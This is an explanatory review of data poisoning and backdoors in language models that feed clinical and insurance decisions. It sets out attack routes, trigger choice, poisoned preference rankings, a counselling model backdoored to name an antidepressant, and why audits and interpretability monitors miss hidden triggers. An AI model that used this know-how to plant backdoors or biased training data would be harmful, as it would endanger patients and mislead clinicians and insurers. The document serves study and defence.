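# Data poisoning and backdoors in generative models that feed clinical and insurance decisions

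## Generative models in decision pipelines, and how they can be tampered with

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. An attacker can use it to implant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Much of the early research concerned systems that sort images or emails into categories. Generative models write text, and a wrong sentence in a fluent paragraph can be harder to notice than a wrong category.

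In medicine, people and other software act on the text that generative models produce. Language models already help to write clinical notes, suggest diagnoses and answer patients (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*). A decision pipeline is the chain from an input record through a model's output to an action, such as a prescription, a referral or a denied claim.

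### One claim from start to finish

In an invented example, a doctor asks an insurer to pay for an MRI scan of the lower spine for a patient with back pain. The doctor's two-page note records that the patient completed seven weeks of physiotherapy and did not improve. The insurer's model condenses the note to a five-line summary that includes the physiotherapy. A second program extracts the number of weeks completed from the summary and enters 7 in a form. The insurer's rule is to pay for the scan if this value is six or more, so the claim is approved.

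Suppose the summary records only that the patient "has started physiotherapy". The second program finds no completed course and enters 0, and the rule denies the claim. Every step after the summary works as designed. The rule uses only that number, and no later step checks it against the note. A human reviewer could open the note and find the seven weeks, but may not do so with a tidy summary on the screen and forty claims waiting.

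The error is small, and ordinary software turned a slight difference in wording into a denial. The error also looks exactly like an accidental one, because models omit details from summaries even when nobody has tampered with them. A single wrong denial is therefore very weak evidence of tampering.

### What training changes

A language model is a function that takes text as input and produces text as output. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, write it as *f*: X → Y, with parameters θ. These parameters, also called weights, are learned numbers, often billions of them, and they contain no readable list of rules that an inspector could check. Training changes the weights, but ordinary use does not.

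In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, much of it collected from the public web. This gives the model a general command of language and broad but imprecise knowledge. Few hospitals or insurers would pretrain a model themselves, so most start from one that somebody else has pretrained.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. For the insurer's summariser, these might be a few thousand clinical notes, each paired with a good summary. People have to write or check the pairs, so the sets are small and comparatively clean.

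In preference training, people compare two answers or vote an answer up or down, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of answers they approved more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate model first learns to predict the human ratings. Newer methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization) and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) adjust the weights directly from the ratings.

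An adapter is a small add-on set of weights that a developer trains instead of the full model. The most common method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to them. The resulting file is small enough to share easily. Abtahi and colleagues describe such methods as widely used for medical language models.

### Poisoning, backdoors and two things that are neither

Fine-tuning looks for weights that make the example answers probable. For a training set *D* of notes *x* and wanted summaries *y*, it lowers the sum

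$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in D} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to summary *y* after note *x*. An attacker who slips extra pairs into *D* adds terms to this sum, and the procedure treats every term alike. It has no separate notion of a true summary.

What the model learns depends on how the attacker's pairs differ from the rest. If the bad summaries all belong to notes that mention one clinic, and no other notes mention it, the model can learn to leave out a physiotherapy course for that clinic's patients while summarising everyone else's notes normally. This behaviour is a backdoor, and the clinic's name is its trigger. A trigger can also be a phrase, a writing style or a topic. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, adds in its glossary of attacks on machine learning that a trigger must be rare in normal use, since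 otherwise users would notice. NIST also lists "trojan" as a near-synonym for the trigger pattern.

The attacker might instead want the model to understate physiotherapy in every note. This is untriggered bias, an implanted shift that affects all answers on a subject. Clean training examples on the subject counteract the poisoned ones. The bias is also harder to hide, because anyone who tests the model on that subject may notice it.

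Two other attacks can produce the same false summary without changing the model's weights. In prompt injection, someone places instructions in text that the model will read, such as a line in an attached referral letter telling it to omit the physiotherapy. This works because, as NIST explains, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. The other attack targets retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant ones along with the question. Someone who plants a page with a false coverage criterion in the insurer's policy database can corrupt the answers that draw on that page. Security writers often call this knowledge-base poisoning, a term easily confused with data poisoning.

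The practical difference lies in the repair. Delete the letter or the planted page and the model is back to normal. After data poisoning there may be nothing wrong in the patient's file at all, and every copy of the model carries the fault to wherever someone installs it. (An attacker with access to the model file can also alter the weights directly, with no training data involved.)

### How researchers score an attack

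Researchers often use three measures in experiments on backdoors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) defines them for a harmless test case, a model that switches from English to German when a text contains a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of texts with the trigger on which the model switches. Clean accuracy is the share of texts without the trigger on which it stays in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of texts with a similar but different trigger on which it stays in English. Other researchers use clean accuracy more broadly to mean how well a tampered model does its normal job on ordinary inputs, which is the useful sense for a clinical system.

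For example, a tester who knows the trigger for the insurer's summariser might prepare 1,000 notes, all for patients who finished their physiotherapy. The clinic's name appears in 200 of them, a similar name appears in another 100, and the remaining 700 are ordinary.

| Notes | Tampered model | Untampered copy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with the trigger | omits the course in 180: attack success rate 90% | omits it in 10 (5%) |
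| 700 ordinary | reports the course in 665: clean accuracy 95% | reports it in 665 (95%) |
| 100 with a similar name | reports the course in 95: near-trigger accuracy 95% | reports it in 95 (95%) |

In the right-hand column, the untampered copy also fails on 5% of the trigger notes, so the attack accounts for 85 of the 90 percentage points. A high attack success rate can overstate the attack's effect when the untampered model is already unreliable.

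A real auditor does not know the trigger. If the clinic's name appears in one note in 5,000, a random sample of 1,000 notes has only about an 18% chance of including it, and the auditor would mistake a single bad summary for one of the model's ordinary errors. High near-trigger accuracy makes the backdoor even harder to find, because a note containing a phrase close to the trigger will usually still get a correct summary.

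These scores suit backdoors, but they have to be adapted for untriggered bias. Without a trigger, there are no near-trigger inputs to test. The attack success rate becomes the share of all questions on the targeted subject that get the attacker's answer, and clean accuracy must be measured on questions about other subjects.

### Who can reach the training data: anyone who publishes on the web

Up to 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could actually do this, and found two ways.

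An attacker can poison training data by buying expired web domains. Many large collections of images and captions are too big or legally awkward to distribute whole, so their makers publish a list of web addresses and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues checked ten such datasets and found that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M.

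The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests they received, answering each with an error message instead of poisoned data. By their count, attackers could have tampered with more than 800 downloads over six months. To test whether poisoning such a small share of a dataset would matter, they replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image-recognition model on it. The model mislabelled the targeted picture in 60% of trials. They also looked for signs of real attacks and found one suspicious domain, which belonged to a speculator who was using it to serve advertisements.

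The other route for poisoned data is Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but model developers train on periodic snapshots, and any bad edit live when a snapshot is taken stays in it permanently. The snapshots were taken on a public, predictable schedule. Carlini and colleagues used past edit histories, without making any edits themselves, to estimate that well-timed changes could have got into 6.5% of English articles, with a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They expected edit limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below that. Souly and colleagues calculated that the 6.5% would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset.

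Six of the image datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes at all, and the most popular download tool can check them. Three large datasets released after the warning had no such hashes. A strict check would also discard many images that are still online. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded one 2018 dataset again in 2023, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched their original hashes.

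Later work suggests that attackers need less poisoned data than earlier work implied, but nobody has publicly demonstrated an end-to-end attack through web data. Souly and colleagues say they do not show such an attack, because they did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the fine-tuning and safety training that a realistic product goes through.

In early 2024 a research team made up a disease, "bixonimania", and described it in two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, where studies appear without peer review. Chatbots then presented the disease as real, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. So a few public pages can put a false medical claim into a chatbot's answers. This counts as data poisoning if the chatbot was trained on the pages, which changed its weights, but not if it found them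 by searching the web as it answered.

### A user whose feedback is reused

Some providers collect users' votes on answers and periodically retrain their models on them. An attacker needs only an ordinary account to exploit this. Such an attacker seems to have very little power, since users can vote on what the model writes but cannot write the training examples.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found a way around the restriction. The attacker words a request so that the model produces either a true statement or a false one, with roughly even odds, and votes for the false one whenever it appears. In the main experiment, they trained a small open model on 2,000 rated answers, a tenth of them malicious. The share of two-option questions in which the model picked a false claim about an imaginary animal rose from 5% before training to up to 65% afterwards. Its score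 on a general knowledge test barely changed.

The effect was much weaker with open questions. At the same volume of feedback, the model reverted to its original answers about the animal. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, it gave false answers 16% of the time. By contrast, insecure code appeared in 60% of open-ended coding answers at the original, smaller volume of feedback. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a tendency a model already has than to teach it a new fact. If they are right, the insurer's summariser would be easier to manipulate into leaving out details, because such models already tend to do so.

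For false financial headlines, the model chose the false option 80.7% of the time after the attack, but it had already done so 34% of the time before. Hillel and colleagues describe the effect under DPO as comparable to the effect under KTO, their main method, but the DPO figures of 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open ones look much weaker. They also assembled the feedback logs themselves, so the attack did not have to pass a commercial provider's filters. The attack works on small models in the laboratory, but nobody has shown it against a deployed clinical product.

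Older and simpler systems have suffered attacks of this general kind. NIST lists Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted within a day in 2016; campaigns that sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter; and doctored samples that caused the VirusTotal malware service to misclassify a family of ransomware. In each case the system kept learning from whatever outsiders sent it. NIST still regards poisoning as difficult to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training. A clinical model that stays fixed between reviewed updates gives outsiders fewer chances to corrupt it than Tay did.

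### Annotators and data suppliers

Annotators are paid to write or rank example answers, and data suppliers sell or donate finished datasets. Both can put text of their choice directly into the training data, which a voting user cannot do. To measure the effect of this access, Hillel and colleagues repeated the imaginary-animal experiment with the same number of examples, a tenth of them malicious as before, but inserted the false answers directly. The model gave the false claim in response to 97% of two-option questions and 93% of open ones, whereas the voting attack with that many examples had failed on open questions.

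In nearly every laboratory study of poisoned fine-tuning, the researcher acts as a dishonest supplier, so there is ample evidence of what such a supplier could do. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned one of OpenAI's commercial models on poisoned data through the company's public service. It is plausible that an attacker could become a supplier, but there is less evidence of how easily. Developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that attackers might infiltrate these contractors, but they call the feasibility of this "less well studied" than poisoning through the web.

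### Staff who write records

Hospital staff could also tamper with a model that the hospital trains on its own records. Abtahi and colleagues name radiology technicians, pathology staff, documentation staff, data analysts and research coordinators as people who could add false material during their normal work. They would not need access to the model, its code or the computers that train it, but the hospital would have to retrain the model on what they entered.

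How much such a person controls depends on what the model is learning to do. If it is learning to write clinical notes, the false note is the output it learns to imitate. If it is learning to summarise notes, the false note is only the input, and somebody else writes the summary it learns from. As long as that summary accurately reflects the note, the model learns nothing false about how to summarise. Abtahi and colleagues do not draw this distinction, which considerably limits this route into a system like the insurer's.

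The evidence here is also the thinnest. Abtahi and colleagues took success rates from laboratory studies, many of them on general-purpose benchmarks, and applied them to hospital scenarios they devised, which they label as projections and "not documented incidents". In one scenario, which requires no staff access, recruited patients would visit clinics and recite scripted histories, which doctors or transcription software would record as genuine. They give that scenario their lowest confidence rating and know of no precedent for it.

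## Hidden triggers taught through fine-tuning data

A dishonest supplier of training data could plant the clinic-name backdoor in the insurer's summariser. The supplier would only add pairs of notes and summaries, and through ordinary fine-tuning on them the summariser would learn to omit the physiotherapy course whenever the clinic's name appears.

### Why a conditional rule fits best

Poisoned pairs split the quantity that fine-tuning lowers into two sums:

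$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;+ \sum_{(x,y^*)\in D_{\text{poison}}} -\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x \oplus t)$$

Here *t* is the trigger, $x \oplus t$ is a note that contains it, and $y^*$ is the summary the attacker wants. The first sum runs over the honest pairs and the second over the poisoned ones.

Suppose the training set holds 5,000 notes, all for patients who finished their physiotherapy. Of these, 4,900 don't name the clinic, and their summaries report the physiotherapy. The other 100 name the clinic, and their summaries omit the physiotherapy. For simplicity, this example considers only whether the model reports the physiotherapy.

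A model that does not use the clinic's name has to assign the same probability of omission to every note. Its loss is lowest, at about 490 (with natural logarithms), when that probability is 2%, the share of omissions in the whole set. A model that omits the course with 99% probability when the name is present, and 1% when it is absent, has a loss of about 50. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so it shifts them towards making omission depend on the clinic's name.

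The general result is just as simple. Take any group of notes that the model can tell apart from the rest, and suppose that *k* of their summaries omit the course while *m* report it. If the model omits it with probability *q*, the group adds

$$-k\log q - m\log(1-q)$$

to the loss, and this is lowest at $q = k/(k+m)$. Among notes without the clinic's name, *k* is 0 and so is the best *q*. Among notes with the name, *m* is 0 and the best *q* is 1.

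Correct examples from the same clinic can weaken the backdoor. If the set also contained 300 correctly summarised notes from that clinic, the best *q* for the clinic would fall to 100/400, or 25%. Software that always picks the most likely wording would then usually produce the correct summary. An attacker therefore needs a trigger that is rare in the training data. Users might also notice a common one.

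A real model generalises from examples rather than storing a separate entry for each kind of note, so it may pick up on the wrong difference. If the 100 poisoned notes were also the only ones about back pain, the model could learn to omit physiotherapy for every patient with back pain. Unpoisoned notes that match the poisoned ones in everything but the trigger prevent this, because omitting physiotherapy for those notes increases the first sum. The developer usually supplies most of these notes unknowingly, by training on ordinary records.

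In *BadToken*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much the clean examples matter when planting a backdoor in models that describe pictures. Their training loss has one part for images with the trigger and another for clean images. With both parts, the attacker's text appeared for 1% of clean images in one version of the attack and for none in the other. When they removed the part for clean images, those figures rose to 90% and 100%, respectively. The model still learned the attacker's text, but produced it so often that anyone trying it out would have noticed.

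### Why ordinary tests miss it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. If none of the questions contains the trigger, the score depends only on how the model behaves without it. A good score is then no evidence against a backdoor that changes the model's behavior on, for example, one clinic's notes. Fine-tuning on mostly clean data can easily raise the score, even when the rest is poisoned.

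In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) study an attack in which someone publishes training data that improves benchmark scores but includes poisoned examples. Developers adopt the data because of the higher scores. The researchers tested the attack on two small open models and three tasks, under five arrangements of who controls the data and how the developer uses it. In all 30 combinations, the benchmark score rose and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new inputs containing the trigger.

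One task, which is close to medicine, uses FalseReject, a benchmark of harmless questions that overcautious models tend to refuse. The tampered models scored better on it than before, but they refused harmless questions about preventing self-harm or reducing the danger of an overdose. A hospital choosing a model by its score would have preferred the tampered one. However, between 2% and 10% of the source examples were poisoned, which would be hard to get past a careful curator, and the models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters.

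### What can serve as a trigger

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that early attacks on language models made classifiers mislabel texts containing certain rare words. Attackers of generative models have a wider choice of triggers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that a trigger can consist of small pieces scattered over a conversation. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on cleaning tampered models, calls an attack "triggerless" when a topic or a sentence pattern sets it off. Such attacks still depend on a condition in the input, so they count as backdoors in the usual sense.

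The examples below are invented. The right-hand column gives the likeliest way for each trigger to reach a clinical note or a claim.

| Trigger | Example | How it would get into a record |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word or string | a meaningless code | somebody has to type it in, perhaps in a free-text field |
| Fixed phrase | a stock sentence from one company's note template | by itself, wherever doctors use that template |
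| Date | any visit after a certain day | by itself, since almost every record carries a date |
| Sentence structure | an unusual order of clauses | by chance, or through a template |
| Writing style | an angry or pleading tone | by itself in patients' messages and appeal letters, seldom in doctors' notes |
| Related meaning | any complaint about eyesight | by itself, with the patient's condition |
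| Named entity | a clinic, a drug or an insurance plan | by itself, since most claims name all three |
| Combination | one drug together with one plan | by itself, but rarely |

A meaningless code used as a trigger lets the attacker choose exactly which patients the backdoor affects, but someone has to insert the code into each patient's record. Triggers that occur naturally in records need no further work once the poisoned data is in the training set, but the attacker can't choose individual patients. That may not matter to a company that wants to undermine a rival's drug.

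The best natural triggers are rare in the training data but common in the records the model processes later. A frequent symptom is a poor choice because the many unpoisoned notes that mention it train the model to give correct answers. A newly marketed drug is a better choice. A future date would be ideal because no genuine note can contain it yet, but someone would probably notice a batch of training records dated next year.

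*SCOUT* (2025), a paper on defending fine-tuned models, describes two backdoor attacks that researchers built against medical models. In one, a common symptom word biases the output towards diagnoses related to high blood pressure, which could benefit a drug maker. In the other, words about vision make a consultation system recommend a particular provider and add a link for booking an appointment. Both triggers fit naturally in the text, unlike the odd strings and out-of-place sentences used in older attacks.

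A writing style can act as a trigger without any fixed words. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite about 1% of the training instructions in an emotional tone while keeping their meaning, and paired each with the attacker's answer. Four models of about 7 billion parameters then gave that answer to more than 98% of test inputs in the same tone. The researchers also rewrote emotional inputs in neutral language and checked surface features, and found no single word or other surface cue that fully explained the effect. An insurer's model that reads appeal letters would process many written in an angry or pleading tone. However, the attacker's answers in this study were fixed responses or category labels, and teaching a model to change one fact in an otherwise accurate summary is a different and probably harder task.

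Patients' own characteristics could also serve as triggers. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that subtle demographic markers might make a clinical model recommend too little pain relief for certain groups, though they present this as a possibility, not an experimental result. Such a backdoor would be hard to recognise because untampered models can have similar biases.

### Poisoned rankings

A backdoor can also enter through preference training, where the attacker ranks answers instead of writing them. Rando and Tramèr (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They imagined an annotator who wants a secret word that stops a chatbot from refusing harmful requests.

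In reinforcement learning from human feedback, each annotation consists of a prompt *p*, a chosen answer $x^+$ and a rejected answer $x^-$. A reward model learns to give each answer a score *r*, usually by lowering

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(p, x^+) - r(p, x^-)\big)$$

where σ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. The dishonest annotator adds the secret word to some prompts and picks the harmful answer. To fit both kinds of pair, the reward model has to prefer harmless answers without the word and harmful ones with it. It is the same conditional rule as in the insurer's summariser, with scores in place of sentences.

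Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack by altering a public set of annotations. On untouched data, the reward model scored the harmless answer higher in about 75% of test pairs. After they poisoned 0.5% of the annotations, that figure fell to 44% when the secret word was present, so the model scored the harmful answer higher in most pairs. Without the word, accuracy held up even when 10% of the annotations were poisoned. Seven trigger strings worked about equally well, including one that was a single character.

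Getting the behaviour into the finished chatbot was much harder and required poisoning around 5% of the annotations. During the last stage of training, the chatbot writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. Because the annotator can no longer supply a harmful answer to imitate, the chatbot has to produce one itself before the reward model can reinforce it. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts at this stage, which helps the attacker. The attack needed fewer poisoned annotations if training ran longer or if it covered only one harmful topic.

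Abtahi and colleagues write that an annotator could use malicious rankings to plant a backdoor in a model's medical decisions, and that such attacks succeed with less than 1% of the training data poisoned. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, poisoning that little data backdoored the reward model but not the chatbot that people would use. DPO has no separate reward model to protect the chatbot. The voting attack in *LLM Hypnosis* had only weak effects under DPO, but that attack planted false claims and used no trigger. *PoisonBench* (2024) provides a standard way to compare preference-learning methods under attack.

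### A counselling model that names a drug

The closest experiment to a harmful clinical recommendation comes from Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*. They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), on Chinese psychological counselling dialogues. The attack makes the AI counsellor recommend an antidepressant by name when the client uses a certain phrase of despair. A client could easily type that phrase unprompted. The trigger also selects people in a bad state, who may be less inclined to question the advice.

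In the scenario, two people conspire to contribute dialogues to a dataset, one playing the client and the other the counsellor. The researchers simulated this by editing existing dialogues in which the client expressed something similar to the trigger phrase. They substituted the trigger phrase and had GPT-4o work the recommendation into the counsellor's reply so that the conversation still read naturally. They added up to 500 of these dialogues to each of two training sets.

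The test used 134 other dialogues containing the trigger, which were held out from training. A reply counted as a success only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both judged that it proposed a specific antidepressant, rather than medication in general. They did not check which drug it was, so a success does not necessarily mean the model named the attacker's drug. The untampered models never proposed a specific antidepressant. The tampered models did so in 8% to 19% of cases with 100 poisoned dialogues, and in 82% to 92% with 500.

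In ordinary conversations, named recommendations stayed below 0.5%. Automatic measures of counselling quality barely changed, so a developer comparing the models before and after would have seen nothing wrong.

Xia and colleagues also tried slower forms of persuasion. In one, the model comforts the client, then brings up treatment, and names a drug only in its third reply. In the other, the model talks with a simulated client for 15 turns, and a reply counts if it steers the client towards professional assessment, therapy or medication. These are the results with 500 poisoned dialogues:

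| Training set and model | Names a drug at once | Completes the three steps | Steers in open conversation | Untampered model, same conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsyDT, Llama 3 | 84% | 66% | 87% | 60% |
| PsyDT, Qwen2 | 92% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| PsyDial, Llama 3 | 85% | 57% | 93% | 43% |
| PsyDial, Qwen2 | 82% | 64% | 77% | 58% |

In open conversation, the backdoor accounts for only part of the steering. When Xia and colleagues gave the untampered model the same conversation histories, it often steered the client the same way (last column). The backdoor itself added about 8 to 50 percentage points, mostly in the early turns. For Llama 3 on the PsyDT data, the gap between the backdoored and untampered models shrank from 56 points over the first three turns to 5 points over the last five, probably because any counsellor will keep discussing treatment once the subject has come up. Urging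 a desperate person to seek professional help is also often good advice, so the immediate naming of a drug is much clearer evidence of harm.

Xia and colleagues put the share of poisoned data below 0.6% for the immediate attack, but they count single replies. 500 poisoned dialogues make up about a tenth of all dialogues in the enlarged PsyDT set and a sixth of those in PsyDial, so two contributors would have to get a great many conversations accepted.

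The attack also worked on an English dataset. With 137 poisoned dialogues and an English trigger, Llama 3 named an antidepressant in 96% of cases. A similar attack made a mathematics tutor endorse a pupil's wrong solution in 75 of 76 problems. These experiments involved no real clients. GPT-4o helped write the poisoned dialogues and judge the outcomes, so the scores may partly reflect its bias toward certain phrasing, though a manual check of sampled judgements somewhat reduces this concern.

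### Predicting deaths from hospital notes

*BadCLM* (Lyu, Bi and colleagues, 2024) used real hospital records to test a backdoor attack on classifiers. These models read a patient's notes and output "alive" or "death" to predict whether the patient will survive the hospital stay. The experiment can show that clinical language doesn't prevent a backdoor, but because the models write no text, it cannot show how a poisoned summary or recommendation would read.

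Lyu and colleagues put a short meaningless string into some of the training notes from MIMIC-III, a public research database of intensive-care records, and switched those notes' labels. The data covered 14,068 hospital visits for training and 3,107 for testing. They poisoned four BERT-type models this way, an older and much smaller design than today's chatbots. On notes with the string, the tampered models gave the attacker's label 88% to 91% of the time.

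On ordinary notes, the four models performed about as well as before. AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, changed by 0.01 or less for three of them and rose from 0.83 to 0.86 for the fourth.

The attack had a 90.3% success rate both for turning "death" into "alive" and for turning "alive" into "death". The second result is more convincing, because predicting death for patients who survived goes against the model's normal tendency to predict survival. Only 359 of the 3,107 test patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right 88% of the time, and the tampered models were right about 89% of the time on ordinary notes. The tampered models therefore probably miss many deaths even without a trigger, and Lyu and colleagues give no comparable success rate for an untampered model.

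BadCLM also differs from the dishonest supplier's attack in how it trains the model. Models of this kind contain attention heads, components that determine how much each word draws on every other word. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes how some of these heads in tampered classifiers concentrate on trigger words instead of words such as "brilliant" in a film review. BadCLM adds a term to the training loss that encourages this shift. Somebody who only supplies data cannot change the training loss, so the 90% applies to an attacker who runs the training. An earlier paper, *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021), had already reported control over mortality predictions, with a trigger that imitates the properties of ordinary medical variables.

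### Text written from X-rays

Some generative models take an image and a question and write a description. A backdoor in such a model can let a visual trigger in the image change the text. Yuan and colleagues tested one kind of backdoor that replaces a chosen word wherever it would have appeared in the description, and another that adds a sentence without changing the rest.

In a medical test, researchers fine-tuned a general-purpose model on 2,000 chest X-rays. The trigger was a side marker, the small letter on an X-ray that identifies the patient's left or right side. When the marker was present, the model was trained to describe the X-ray as usual and then recommend a medicine, for which the researchers used a made-up name. It did so for 98% of 50 test images with the marker and for 2% of images without it. The untampered model never recommended the medicine.

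Side markers appear on many X-rays, so an attack with this trigger would activate constantly and someone would soon notice. An unfamiliar drug name at the end of a description is also easy to spot. Word replacement would be more dangerous in radiology, where "left" and "right" or "no fracture" and "fracture" differ by one word. Yuan and colleagues tested word replacement on street scenes but not on X-rays. In the street scenes, a tampered model described a red traffic light as green in all 50 test images that contained the trigger, a speed-limit sign.

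This is weak evidence about radiology reports because GPT-4 wrote the descriptions used for training, no radiologist judged the output, and the attacker was the model's developer or provider, with full control over its weights. Lyu's dissertation describes attacks on similar models by someone who lacks the original training data. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) warns that one tampered image-reading component can affect every model built on it.

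### What a trigger does inside the model

The loss explains why a model learns a conditional rule, but not how the weights carry it out. A research group at Inria, the French computing institute, has studied this in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. Gaperon's developers planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data. Three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French, and another three make it continue in German. Because the researchers knew the triggers and software can recognise the output language, they could trace the process from trigger to output.

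A language model processes text in a series of layers. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) copied internal signals from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one to see which parts made a difference. The model detected the trigger within the first quarter of its layers. The researchers then listed the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most when the model continued text already in French or German. Depending on the model and the language, three to six heads were on both lists, whereas chance would almost never produce more than one.

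So the backdoor mostly reused components that the model already had. If clinical backdoors work the same way, the insurer's summariser, which already leaves things out of every summary, would only need to learn when to omit a course of physiotherapy. Lasnier and colleagues regard it as an open question whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components like this.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger in more detail in the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers. Between the third and seventh layers, many attention heads each contribute a little to combining the Latin words into a single signal at the last position in the text. That signal then passes through the middle layers, and the final layer does most of the conversion into French.

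Across much of the model's middle layers, a simple classifier that recognises French from internal activity still detected English. Yet disrupting the signal there stopped the switch to French, so the signal must have been present in another form. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that it runs at right angles to the model's usual representation of French, but they concede that this representation is poorly defined in those layers. It is clearer that a monitor looking for signs of the coming output could miss them until the last moment. Disrupting the position that carries the signal removed the backdoor but also damaged the model's normal abilities.

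A more precise tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, might remove one without the other. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained many of these on the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models. For each feature, they measured how reliably it identified prompts with the trigger and tested whether changing it changed the output language.

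Features that detected the trigger often did not control the model's response to it. One feature from the output of the attention heads identified the French trigger perfectly, but removing the features selected from that part of the model did nothing to stop the switch to French, and strengthening them produced French in only 1% of ordinary English prompts. Features from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, did control the switch. In the best run, removing a selected set cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and strengthening a single feature produced French in 89% of ordinary prompts.

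For German, the strongest removal cut the rate from 92% to zero, but strengthening features in the corresponding runs produced almost no German. Antoun and colleagues point out that German made up less than 1% of the training text. It may be easier to disrupt a behaviour the model rarely uses than to produce it.

A feature that activates on the trigger can therefore be used to detect it, but not necessarily to disable the backdoor. The researchers found such features by comparing prompts with and without a known trigger. When they left the trigger out of the autoencoders' training text, they still found features that could change the output language. In the middle of the network, however, the autoencoder itself disrupted the backdoor too much for a fair test of removal. In a later layer, removing the selected features reduced French output only from 75% to 39%. The researchers still used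 the trigger to choose and score those features, and a hospital or insurer inspecting a suspect model would not have it.

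## Biased answers that need no trigger

Some attackers don't need a trigger. A company that wants more MRI scans ordered, or an anti-vaccine campaigner, gains most if the model gives everyone the same biased advice.

### How false examples compete with true ones

Without a trigger, nothing in the input distinguishes poisoned examples from clean ones, so the best omission rate, $k/(k+m)$, is the share of false summaries in the whole training set. The 100 poisoned notes that were enough for the clinic backdoor would produce a rate of only 2%. To reach 50%, the attacker would have to supply as many false summaries as there are true ones.

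An untriggered attack is much cheaper on a subject that honest data barely covers. Suppose 40 documents in a huge training set discuss the safety of a new drug, all favourably, and an attacker adds 60 that call it dangerous. By the same formula, the model should call the drug dangerous 60% of the time, and software that always picks the most likely wording would do so nearly every time. Yet the 60 documents might be less than a millionth of the whole set. (Real models also draw on what they have learned about similar drugs, so this is only a rough guide.)

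### False articles in The Pile

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tried this on The Pile, a public collection of text that developers commonly use for pretraining. It combines curated sources, such as medical research from PubMed, with sources that almost anyone can add to, such as the web pages gathered by Common Crawl. Most mentions of medical concepts come from PubMed, but a significant share come from the web pages.

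The researchers chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, The Pile contains more than 14 million references to these 60 topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. Depression, stroke and blood pressure come up most often. The names of specific medicines are among the rarest terms, so a medicine should be an easier target.

Alber and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write the false articles, which imitated research papers and contradicted accepted practice, for example by playing down a procedure's risks. A batch of 50,000 cost less than $100. They then trained seven models from scratch, each with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained one on the original text and each of the other six on text in which false articles about one of the fields made up 0.5% or 1% of the total.

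Those doses were large relative to how often the targeted topics appear. If the three fields come up about equally often, only about 1.5% of documents mention any of the 20 targeted topics, many of them just in passing. The poisoned models wrote more harmful text about those topics, and TechSpot reports that they also did so about medical subjects the attack did not target.

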